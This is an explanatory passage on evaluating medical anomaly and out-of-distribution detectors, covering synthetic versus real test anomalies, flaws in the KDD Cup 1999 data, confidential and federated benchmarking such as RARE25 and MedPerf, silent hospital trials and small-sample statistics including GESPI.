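A detector trained on synthetic anomalies has an advantage when the test anomalies resemble them, and it may lose it on real disease. MOOD-1, for example, was trained to find patches pasted into normal scans, and on chest CT it did best when the test also altered one region of the scan. Vasiliuk and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between training and test, and add that success on such patches has no clinical value because no imaging process produces them. MOOD-1 did badly on movement and interference spikes, which do occur in hospitals.

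The size of the advantage is uncertain. MOOD-1's AUROC for the altered regions on chest CT was 0.80, slightly below the scores of the histogram and feature methods. That figure conflicts with the 11% in the table, because a detector that accepts 11% of shifted scans at this threshold must have an AUROC of at least 0.85. Although MOOD-1 accepted most chest scans from other scanners, every other method accepted more.

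Zimmerer and colleagues raise the same concern about their own challenge. Three of the top teams in 2020 used self-supervised training, in which a network learns from tasks that need no human labels. The organisers say that some of these tasks may have happened to resemble MOOD's anomalies. But they add that these methods also performed best on the natural anomalies in the test, and that later papers applied them successfully to other medical datasets.

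Results on natural anomalies would address the concern better, but the organisers did not publish each team's scores on those cases. Without the scores or the number of cases, outsiders cannot judge how large the lead was or whether it could be due to chance.

The results on tumours and stroke independently check the claim about other datasets. The detectors tested include Poisson image interpolation, which grew out of the method that won MOOD in 2020, and a denoising autoencoder from members of the Canon Medical team. These two ranked 12th and 15th of 19 at finding slices with tumours on T2 scans. Their pixel-level AP was 0.17 and 0.27, compared with 0.02 for guessing and 0.63 for the best of the 19. Both found real tumours, but despite their strong results in MOOD, neither was among the best here. Baugh and colleagues ran both on single slices at reduced resolution, which may have lowered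 their scores.

The two detectors that did best on every set of brain scans also learned from synthetic anomalies, so training on such anomalies was not the problem in itself. Baugh and colleagues used five kinds of alteration and avoided imitating particular diseases, since a detector tailored to known diseases may fail on others.

Resemblance between training and test can also inflate scores on real disease. Baugh and colleagues trained ten models, each on a different selection of three alterations, and averaged their predictions. On T2 tumours, the ten models performed very differently, and some did better alone than any combination. The researchers suggest that blending in foreign tissue and adding smooth noise tend to create bright spots, which look like tumours on T2 scans, while deforming tissue does not. A team that tested only on T2 tumours might choose a model because its training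 happened to suit bright lesions. This supports the MOOD organisers' case for testing on many kinds of anomaly.

Synthetic anomalies can also help when they don't imitate any particular kind of anomaly. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, trained classifiers on normal cases and one known type of anomaly, then added random points spread evenly over the range of possible values. In their medical example, if all the known sick patients have high blood pressure, a classifier may call a patient with dangerously low blood pressure normal, because that patient looks even less like the known sick patients than a healthy patient does. The random points are labelled abnormal and include low blood pressure values, so the classifier can learn to treat those values as abnormal too.

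The researchers tested this on NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections. With the random points, the classifier's AP rose from 0.35 to 0.79 for floods of traffic meant to disable a computer, an attack type absent from training. For probes that search a network for weaknesses, it rose from 0.18 to 0.65. Guessing would have scored 0.43 and 0.20, so the classifier did worse than chance on both without the random points. Across five datasets, the points improved results for 19 of 24 unseen categories.

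The benefit depended on the detector. DeepSAD, a detector based on an autoencoder, did slightly worse on both attacks after Lau and colleagues added random points. They studied only how to train a detector, so their results cannot show whether an artificial test predicts performance on real cases. The attacks in NSL-KDD, one of their five datasets, took place on a simulated network, although they describe all five as real-world data.

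### The simulated network behind KDD Cup 1999

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Recordings from a working network would have exposed private messages, and nobody could have been certain which connections were attacks. The laboratory therefore built a small network that imitated an Air Force base. Programs simulated users browsing the web and sending email, while staff launched attacks at known times so that every attack had a reliable label.

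KDD Cup 1999, a data-mining competition, used a version of the 1998 recordings that summarised each connection in 41 variables, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. The training data had nearly five million connections, about four in five of them attacks, and the test data included attack types absent from training. The dataset was large, free and fully labelled, and researchers used it for many years as a standard test of intrusion and anomaly detectors.

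John McHugh argued in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that the laboratory had never shown that its background traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that cause false alarms. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic, such as damaged packets and the output of badly configured programs. A detector tested on tidier traffic will raise fewer false alarms in testing than in use.

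In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (2003), Mahoney and Chan then reported a specific fault in the 1999 recordings. Every packet carries a counter called "time to live", which each router on its path lowers by one. The counter stood at 127 or 254 in most of the background traffic, while the values 126 and 253 appeared only in attacks. A detector could therefore catch attacks by reading this one number, which depended on how the laboratory had arranged its machines and not on the attacks themselves.

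To reduce such effects, Mahoney and Chan mixed traffic from a university server into the simulation. The five detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, but the reasons for the remaining detections made more sense. Evaluators can do the same whenever they have some real normal data. AADD uses a related approach, altering both classes so that the editing no longer separates them.

The KDD Cup records leave out the time-to-live counter, so that shortcut does not affect them. However, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. A few kinds of flood attack produced enormous numbers of identical records, so a detector could score well by recognising those and little else. The researchers removed the duplicates and released the result as NSL-KDD, but warned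 that it still had some of the problems McHugh had described and might not represent real networks well.

In this case the attacks were fairly realistic, because the staff ran actual attack programs. The faults came largely from the normal traffic and from the way the two kinds of traffic reached the network. An evaluator who checks only whether the anomalies look convincing would miss such faults.

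### What carries over to real use

The false alarm rate is the safest figure to take from an artificial test, provided that the normal cases are real and unaltered. It depends only on normal cases, so the way the evaluator made the anomalies does not affect it. If the normal scans come from the hospital that will use the detector, the rate should hold there until the scanners or patients change. This does not apply to tests such as AADD, where the normal scans are artificial too.

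The number of normal scans still limits how precisely the artificial test can measure a detector's false alarm rate. Kadhim and colleagues had 49 normal pelvic scans in that test, so a 5% false alarm rate corresponds to two or three scans. If a detector flags two of the 49, the 95% confidence interval for its true false alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. Adding artificial anomalies would not narrow that interval.

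Detector rankings on artificial data carry over to real cases when the differences between detectors are large and the images are similar. The best evidence is the comparison of 19 detectors on brain MRI, where the leaders on AADD mostly led on real lesions too. An artificial test is therefore a reasonable way to reduce a long list of candidates to a few, but not to choose between detectors with similar scores. A longer shortlist reduces the risk of dropping a detector that suits a particular disease. Rankings are less reliable across different kinds of image, as Gutbrod and colleagues found when they compared medical images with everyday photographs.

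Absolute scores on artificial data are a poor guide to performance on real cases. A detector with an AUROC of 0.97 on simulated faults missed every gel spacer, while one that scored 0.74 on AADD reached 0.92 on tumours.

A threshold chosen to catch a given share of artificial anomalies is the least dependable result. On chest CT, a single threshold for MOOD-1 missed 11% of scans with an altered region and 73% of those from other scanners. Kadhim and colleagues write that no universal threshold exists and that each hospital has to calibrate its own for its scanners and purpose. A hospital can do this by choosing a false alarm rate its staff can handle and finding the threshold that gives that rate on its own normal scans. To measure how much real disease the detector catches at that threshold, the hospital needs real abnormal cases, some of which it may already have in archives it cannot share.

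## Testing on confidential real cases without releasing them

Hospitals hold real abnormal cases that artificial tests cannot replace, but privacy law usually prevents them from publishing the scans. Evaluators can instead run detectors where the scans are stored. One institution can test many teams' software, or many hospitals can each run the tests and return only the scores. A hospital that has chosen a detector can also test it on its own patients' scans before relying on it.

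### One custodian runs everyone's software

DREAM Challenges, a non-profit series of biomedical competitions that began in 2006, calls the first approach "model to data". The data custodian publishes the file format and a few harmless example files. Each team packs its software into a container, as in MOOD, and the custodian runs it on the confidential cases, compares the output with the labels and returns a score.

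Teams in DREAM's mammography competition also trained their models this way, because they could not download the training images (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*). The US data covered 144,231 examinations of 85,580 women, 952 of whom had cancer. The organisers then ran the finished models on 166,578 examinations from Sweden. The best model had an AUROC of 0.858 on the US data and 0.903 on the Swedish data. At a threshold that found as many cancers as the US radiologists did, it correctly cleared 66.2% of the women without cancer, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists. The task was to predict cancer from labelled examples, not to detect OOD cases.

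Letting outsiders train on the data carries more risk than letting them test on it. A trained model can memorise parts of its training images, and a dishonest team could write a program that hides patient details in its log. The custodian therefore has to restrict the logs and may have to withhold the trained models. Even the reported AUROC can reveal information about patients. For example, a team could submit two versions of a detector that differ only in how they score patients aged over 100. If AUROC rises when the second version scores those patients higher, the team learns that at least one of them is probably labelled abnormal. Rounding the reported AUROC and limiting the number of entries make this harder.

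The custodian also pays for the computing and for staff to help teams whose software fails. Teams cannot see the cases their software got wrong, so they learn less from a bad score than they would from one on public data.

### RARE25: a rare cancer at realistic prevalence

The RARE25 challenge also kept its test images private. The software had to find early neoplasia, abnormal tissue that is or may become cancer, in people with Barrett's oesophagus. In this condition, long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the lower gullet. Patients have regular endoscopies, but few of the images show neoplasia. The table gives the numbers of images from the organisers' report, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026).

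| Images | Without neoplasia | With neoplasia | Share with neoplasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (public) | 2,937 | 158 | 5% |
| Validation (private) | 1,040 | 103 | 9% |
| Test (private) | 23,176 | 3,232 | 12% |

The organisers made the prevalence realistic when they calculated the scores. They kept all 23,176 normal test images and drew about 232 neoplasia images at random, one for every 100 normal ones. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and reported the median score. Their main measure was precision at the threshold that catches 90% of the neoplasia images.

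Eleven teams entered the final test. The winning software's precision was 0.035, or about 28 false alarms for every correct flag. On the full test set, where neoplasia is 12 times as common, its precision was 0.320 and its AUROC was 0.920. Judging by both precision figures, it flagged about a quarter of the normal images.

The winner came first in 60% of the random draws and the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, in 30%. These figures probably understate the uncertainty, because every draw contained the same normal images and the organisers resampled images instead of patients.

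The private images came from 12 medical centres and the training images from only two, so the challenge also tested whether results on public data hold elsewhere. The Tokyo team's model had an average AUROC of 0.946 on held-out parts of the public data. On a separate development set, its AUROC fell to 0.771 and its precision to 0.011, about what guessing would give at 1% prevalence. Another team, Jmees-inc, measured a precision of 0.235 on the public data but did much worse on the leaderboard. The team suspected that some of the challenge's images also appeared in the other public datasets it had used for training.

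RARE25 did not test OOD detection either. Every team trained an ordinary classifier on labelled examples of neoplasia, and Jaspers and colleagues call the absence of anomaly detectors a gap. They want both kinds of method compared under the same rules, because anomaly detectors need fewer labelled examples of disease and might recognise forms of it missing from old records.

*RARE25 Challenge Results*, on the website of the next edition, RARE26, lists the problems that remain. False alarms still limit clinical use. Many of the best entries depend on heavy pretraining or combining many models (the winner combined 40), which smaller hospitals may find hard to reproduce. Benchmark results also do not fully show how the software would perform with other hospitals, devices and patients. All the RARE25 images came from one type of endoscopy system.

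RARE26 has the same target finding and uses the same measure. According to its *Overview & Goals* page, the organisers enlarged the validation set and added a large set of unlabelled images, which could help teams try anomaly detection. That page gives the prevalence of early neoplasia as "typically below 1%", while RARE26's *Task & Evaluation* page gives roughly 1 in 100 and uses that ratio for scoring. At a prevalence of 0.5%, for example, the RARE25 winner's precision would fall to about 0.018.

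The organisers planned to announce the official results at the MICCAI 2026 conference in Strasbourg, according to RARE26's *Phases & Rules*. The competition platform Grand Challenge lists RARE26 as completed, but a web search in October 2026 found no published results.

### Sending the software to many hospitals

RARE25's organisers had to collect images from 12 centres in one place. When hospitals cannot share their data even with organisers, the software can travel instead. MedPerf, an open-source platform described by Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, organises the work as follows:

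1. The organisers define the task and supply one program that prepares the data and another that calculates the scores.
2. Each hospital prepares and labels its own cases. It registers a description of the dataset and a digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later change, but keeps the images.
3. Teams register their models as containers.
4. The hospital downloads the models it has agreed to test and runs them on its own computers.
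5. The hospital checks the scores and decides whether to send them to the organisers.

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge used MedPerf in 2022 to test 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. The models outlined brain tumours on MRI rather than detecting OOD inputs. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms with the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models worked well on average but failed on some kinds of data. A test at one or two hospitals could easily have missed those failures.

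Only scores leave the hospital, but a score based on few patients can still reveal something about them. If a hospital has a single abnormal case and reports a recall of 0%, it has disclosed the result for that patient. The models are more exposed than they would be with one custodian, because every participating hospital receives a copy.

The hospitals bear most of the cost, since each needs suitable computers, staff to run the software and experts to label cases by the same rules. If a model fails at one site, its developers must find the fault without seeing the scan it failed on. The organisers cannot inspect suspicious labels either, so they may be unable to tell whether the model or the labelling is at fault.

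For OOD detection, the organisers must also decide which scores to collect. Suppose normal scans score 0.1 to 0.3 at hospital A and abnormal ones 0.4 to 0.5, while at hospital B normal scans score 0.6 to 0.7 and abnormal ones 0.8 to 0.9. Both hospitals report an AUROC of 1, but no single threshold works for both. A threshold of 0.35 flags every normal scan at B, and one of 0.75 misses every abnormal scan at A.

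The organisers can expose this problem by fixing several thresholds in advance and asking each hospital how many normal and abnormal cases exceed each one. They can add these counts across hospitals, which they cannot do with AUROC values, and still see where a threshold fails.

### Injected cases and cases already in the data

A test on hospital data may still be unrealistic if the evaluator adds the OOD cases artificially. Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni (2026), in *FIDAL*, tested one method on both injected and naturally occurring OOD cases. Their method helps hospitals that keep their data separate choose which images experts should label, and it includes an OOD detector that keeps experts from wasting time on irrelevant images.

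The detector uses a network that other researchers had trained on medical images. For each hospital or scanner, it calculates the mean and variance of the network's features over images already labelled as normal for the task. It scores each unlabelled image by how probable its features are under a distribution with that mean and variance. Otsu's method sets the threshold by splitting the scores into two groups whose averages are as far apart as possible, weighted by the groups' sizes.

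| Images | OOD cases | Origin of the OOD cases | Share of the pool | OOD cases caught | ID cases wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, through a dermatoscope | Ordinary clinical photographs | Injected | 38.7% | 91% | 1% |
| Tissue slides | Blood, blur, bubbles and damaged tissue | Injected | 38.5% | 92% | 2% |
| Mammograms | Skin markers, breast implants, support devices and compression equipment | Already in the data | 4.8% to 13.1%, depending on the scanner | 57% | 23% |

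At these rates, about 98% of the rejected skin images would be OOD. Of the rejected mammograms, about 27% would be OOD at a prevalence of 13.1% and about 11% at 4.8%. Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni also tried three other automatic ways to set the threshold, and none separated the mammogram artefacts cleanly.

An evaluator who had seen only the first two tests would have expected far better results on the mammograms. The comparison does not prove that natural cases are harder in general, since the three tests used different kinds of image and different networks. The injected cases also came from separate collections, while the mammogram artefacts came from the same scanners as the normal images.

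Real examples of the artefacts helped. The full method also avoids images that resemble OOD cases experts have already found at the same site. When this step was removed, the OOD share of the mammograms sent to experts rose from 7.7% to 12.4%.

All three tests used existing research datasets, which the researchers divided to imitate separate institutions. They did not test the method at working hospitals.

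### A silent trial at one hospital

A hospital can check a detector on its own patients by running it silently, so that nobody involved in their care sees the flags. The trial works as follows:

1. **Freeze the detector.** Choose the threshold on earlier scans, then fix it along with the software and the way staff prepare the scans. Any later change starts a new trial.
2. **Write down the rules.** Decide what counts as OOD, how many scans to include and what to do if a reviewer finds something urgent that the treating doctors missed.
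3. **Run it on consecutive scans.** Include every scan in the order it arrives, because staff who choose scans may leave out damaged or unusual ones.
4. **Review the flagged scans and a random sample of the others.** Mix the two groups so that reviewers do not know which scans the detector flagged.
5. **Calculate the results.** Scale up the misses found in the sample to estimate the total.

If the detector protects another model, the hospital should also record that model's output for every scan and later compare it with the confirmed diagnosis. This shows whether the flagged scans are the ones on which the model fails.

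The trial can also show whether the detector is fast enough. In tests on intensive care records, Zadorozhny and colleagues found that two of six detectors were almost 30 times faster than the others at scoring a patient and calculating which variables had raised the score.

Reviewing only the flagged cases measures a detector's precision but not how many OOD cases it misses. Suppose the detector flags 300 of 5,000 scans and reviewers find that 40 of the 300 are OOD. The other 4,700 scans might contain no OOD cases or 400, so recall could be 100% or 9%.

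Now suppose reviewers also read a random tenth of the unflagged scans, 470 in all, and find two OOD cases. Each represents about ten OOD cases among the unflagged scans, so the detector probably missed about 20 and its recall was about 40/60, or 67%. This estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the number of missed cases runs from about 2 to 72, which puts recall between 36% and 94%.

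Even if the sample contained no missed cases, there could be some among the other scans. If the detector had missed 28 cases, a random tenth of the scans would have about a 5% chance (0.9²⁸) of containing none of them. The hospital could therefore be roughly 95% confident only that recall was at least 59% (40 cases found out of 68).

At five minutes per scan, reviewing the 770 scans takes about 64 hours, compared with 417 hours for all 5,000. The hospital can use this time better by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. For example, reviewers could read half of the 700 highest-scoring unflagged scans and 120 of the other 4,000. Each miss in the first group would count as 2 and each in the second as about 33. This gives a more precise estimate if most misses have scores near the threshold, but a single miss among the low-scoring scans would change the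 estimate a lot.

### What 20 or 30 real cases can prove

Even if reviewers find every OOD case, a hospital may end up with only a few dozen. If a detector catches 19 of 20, its measured recall is 95%, but the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 99%. This is the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when the sample is small or the result is close to 100%. With x cases caught out of n, p = x/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

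(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

A detector that catches all 30 of 30 test cases could still miss nearly one anomaly in ten. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses is (1 − m)³⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 9.5%. In general, a test with no misses among n cases rules out miss rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The next table gives the number of real anomalies a hospital needs in order to show, with the same confidence, that the miss rate is below a chosen limit.

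| Misses in the test | To show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

If 1 scan in 100 is abnormal, a hospital needs about 5,900 consecutive scans to find 59 anomalies. Ten hospitals could collect them in a tenth of the time by pooling their counts. But the combined result would be an average across hospitals, and could hide one where the detector works badly.

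These calculations assume that each anomaly comes from a different patient.

### Adding synthetic data to a small real sample

A hospital with few real cases might add synthetic ones to its sample. But if it treats them as real, the error rate has no known limit, because nobody knows how closely they resemble real cases. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, propose GESPI, a method that limits the error rate and can be added to many existing statistical tests, including tests for outliers.

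In outlier detection, the small real sample consists of normal cases. An existing detector scores a new case, and the test compares that score with those of n normal reference cases:

p = (1 + number of reference cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

A small p means that the new case looks unusual. If the test flags every case with p ≤ α, it flags a normal case with probability at most α. With 40 reference cases, however, p cannot be lower than 1/41, or about 2.4%, so the test cannot flag any case at α = 2%.

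GESPI accepts a slightly higher error rate, α + ε, in exchange for the chance to use more data. With α = 2%, ε = 1% and 2,000 synthetic normal cases, it would work like this:

1. Run the test on the 40 real cases at 2%. It flags nothing.
2. Run it on the same 40 cases at 3%. It flags a new case that scores higher than all of them.
3. Run it on the real and synthetic cases together at 2%. It flags a new case if at most 39 of the 2,040 score as high.
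4. Flag the new case if step 1 flags it, or if steps 2 and 3 both do.

GESPI only flags cases that the test in step 2 would also flag, so the probability of flagging a normal case stays at or below 3%, however bad the synthetic data is. If the synthetic data closely resembles the real data, the limit drops to about 2%. With a perfect match, the probability in this example would be about 1.4%, because steps 2 and 3 must both flag the case.

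The guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the synthetic data, but it requires the real reference cases to be normal and to come from the same distribution as the normal cases the hospital will test. A new scanner could break the second requirement. The guarantee limits false alarms, not missed detections.

The 3% limit is an average over all the reference samples the hospital might have drawn. With an unlucky set of 40, the false alarm rate of the test in step 2 could be much higher, and it would exceed about 7% in 1 sample out of 20. Good synthetic data reduces this variation, because step 3 compares each new case with many more reference cases.

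Bashari and colleagues tested outlier detection on three public datasets, which were sensor readings from the space shuttle, the Worldline card payments and KDD Cup 1999. To make their "synthetic" data, they took 2,500 real, unlabelled cases, 5% of them outliers, and removed the 2.5% that a detector scored as most suspicious. GESPI then treated all the remaining cases as normal, although they included at least half of the outliers.

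The main experiment used 100 real reference cases and tested new cases in batches of 20, with one outlier per batch on average. α was set at 15% and ε at 10%. The error rate here is the probability of at least one false alarm in a batch. GESPI's error rate was close to 15% on all three datasets and varied less than the error rate of a test that used only the real cases at the 25% level. On the shuttle data, GESPI caught more outliers than the test with only real cases when both had the same error rate. It did almost as well as an ideal version that knew which of the unlabelled cases were normal.

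The small reference sample helps explain the gain. With 100 reference cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.99%. At the 15% level, the test can't flag a single outlier in a batch of 20, because that requires a p-value of 0.75% or less. At the 25% level, the threshold rises to 1.25%, so the test can flag it.

Synthetic data can look realistic without being useful. In a separate image-classification test, Bashari and colleagues used realistic generated pictures of Siberian huskies. A method that relied on these pictures alone included the correct answer only about 60% of the time, well below its 95% target. The researchers suggest checking whether error rates on the synthetic and real data differ significantly before using the synthetic data.

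GESPI could also help a hospital show that a detector misses few anomalies, although Bashari and colleagues did not test this use. The real and synthetic samples would both be anomalies, and an error would mean concluding that the miss rate is below 10% when it is not. With only real cases and an error limit of 5%, the hospital would need 29 anomalies without a miss. With GESPI, an ε of 2% and enough synthetic anomalies that the detector also catches, it would need 26 real ones. The reduction is small because step 2 still depends entirely on real cases.
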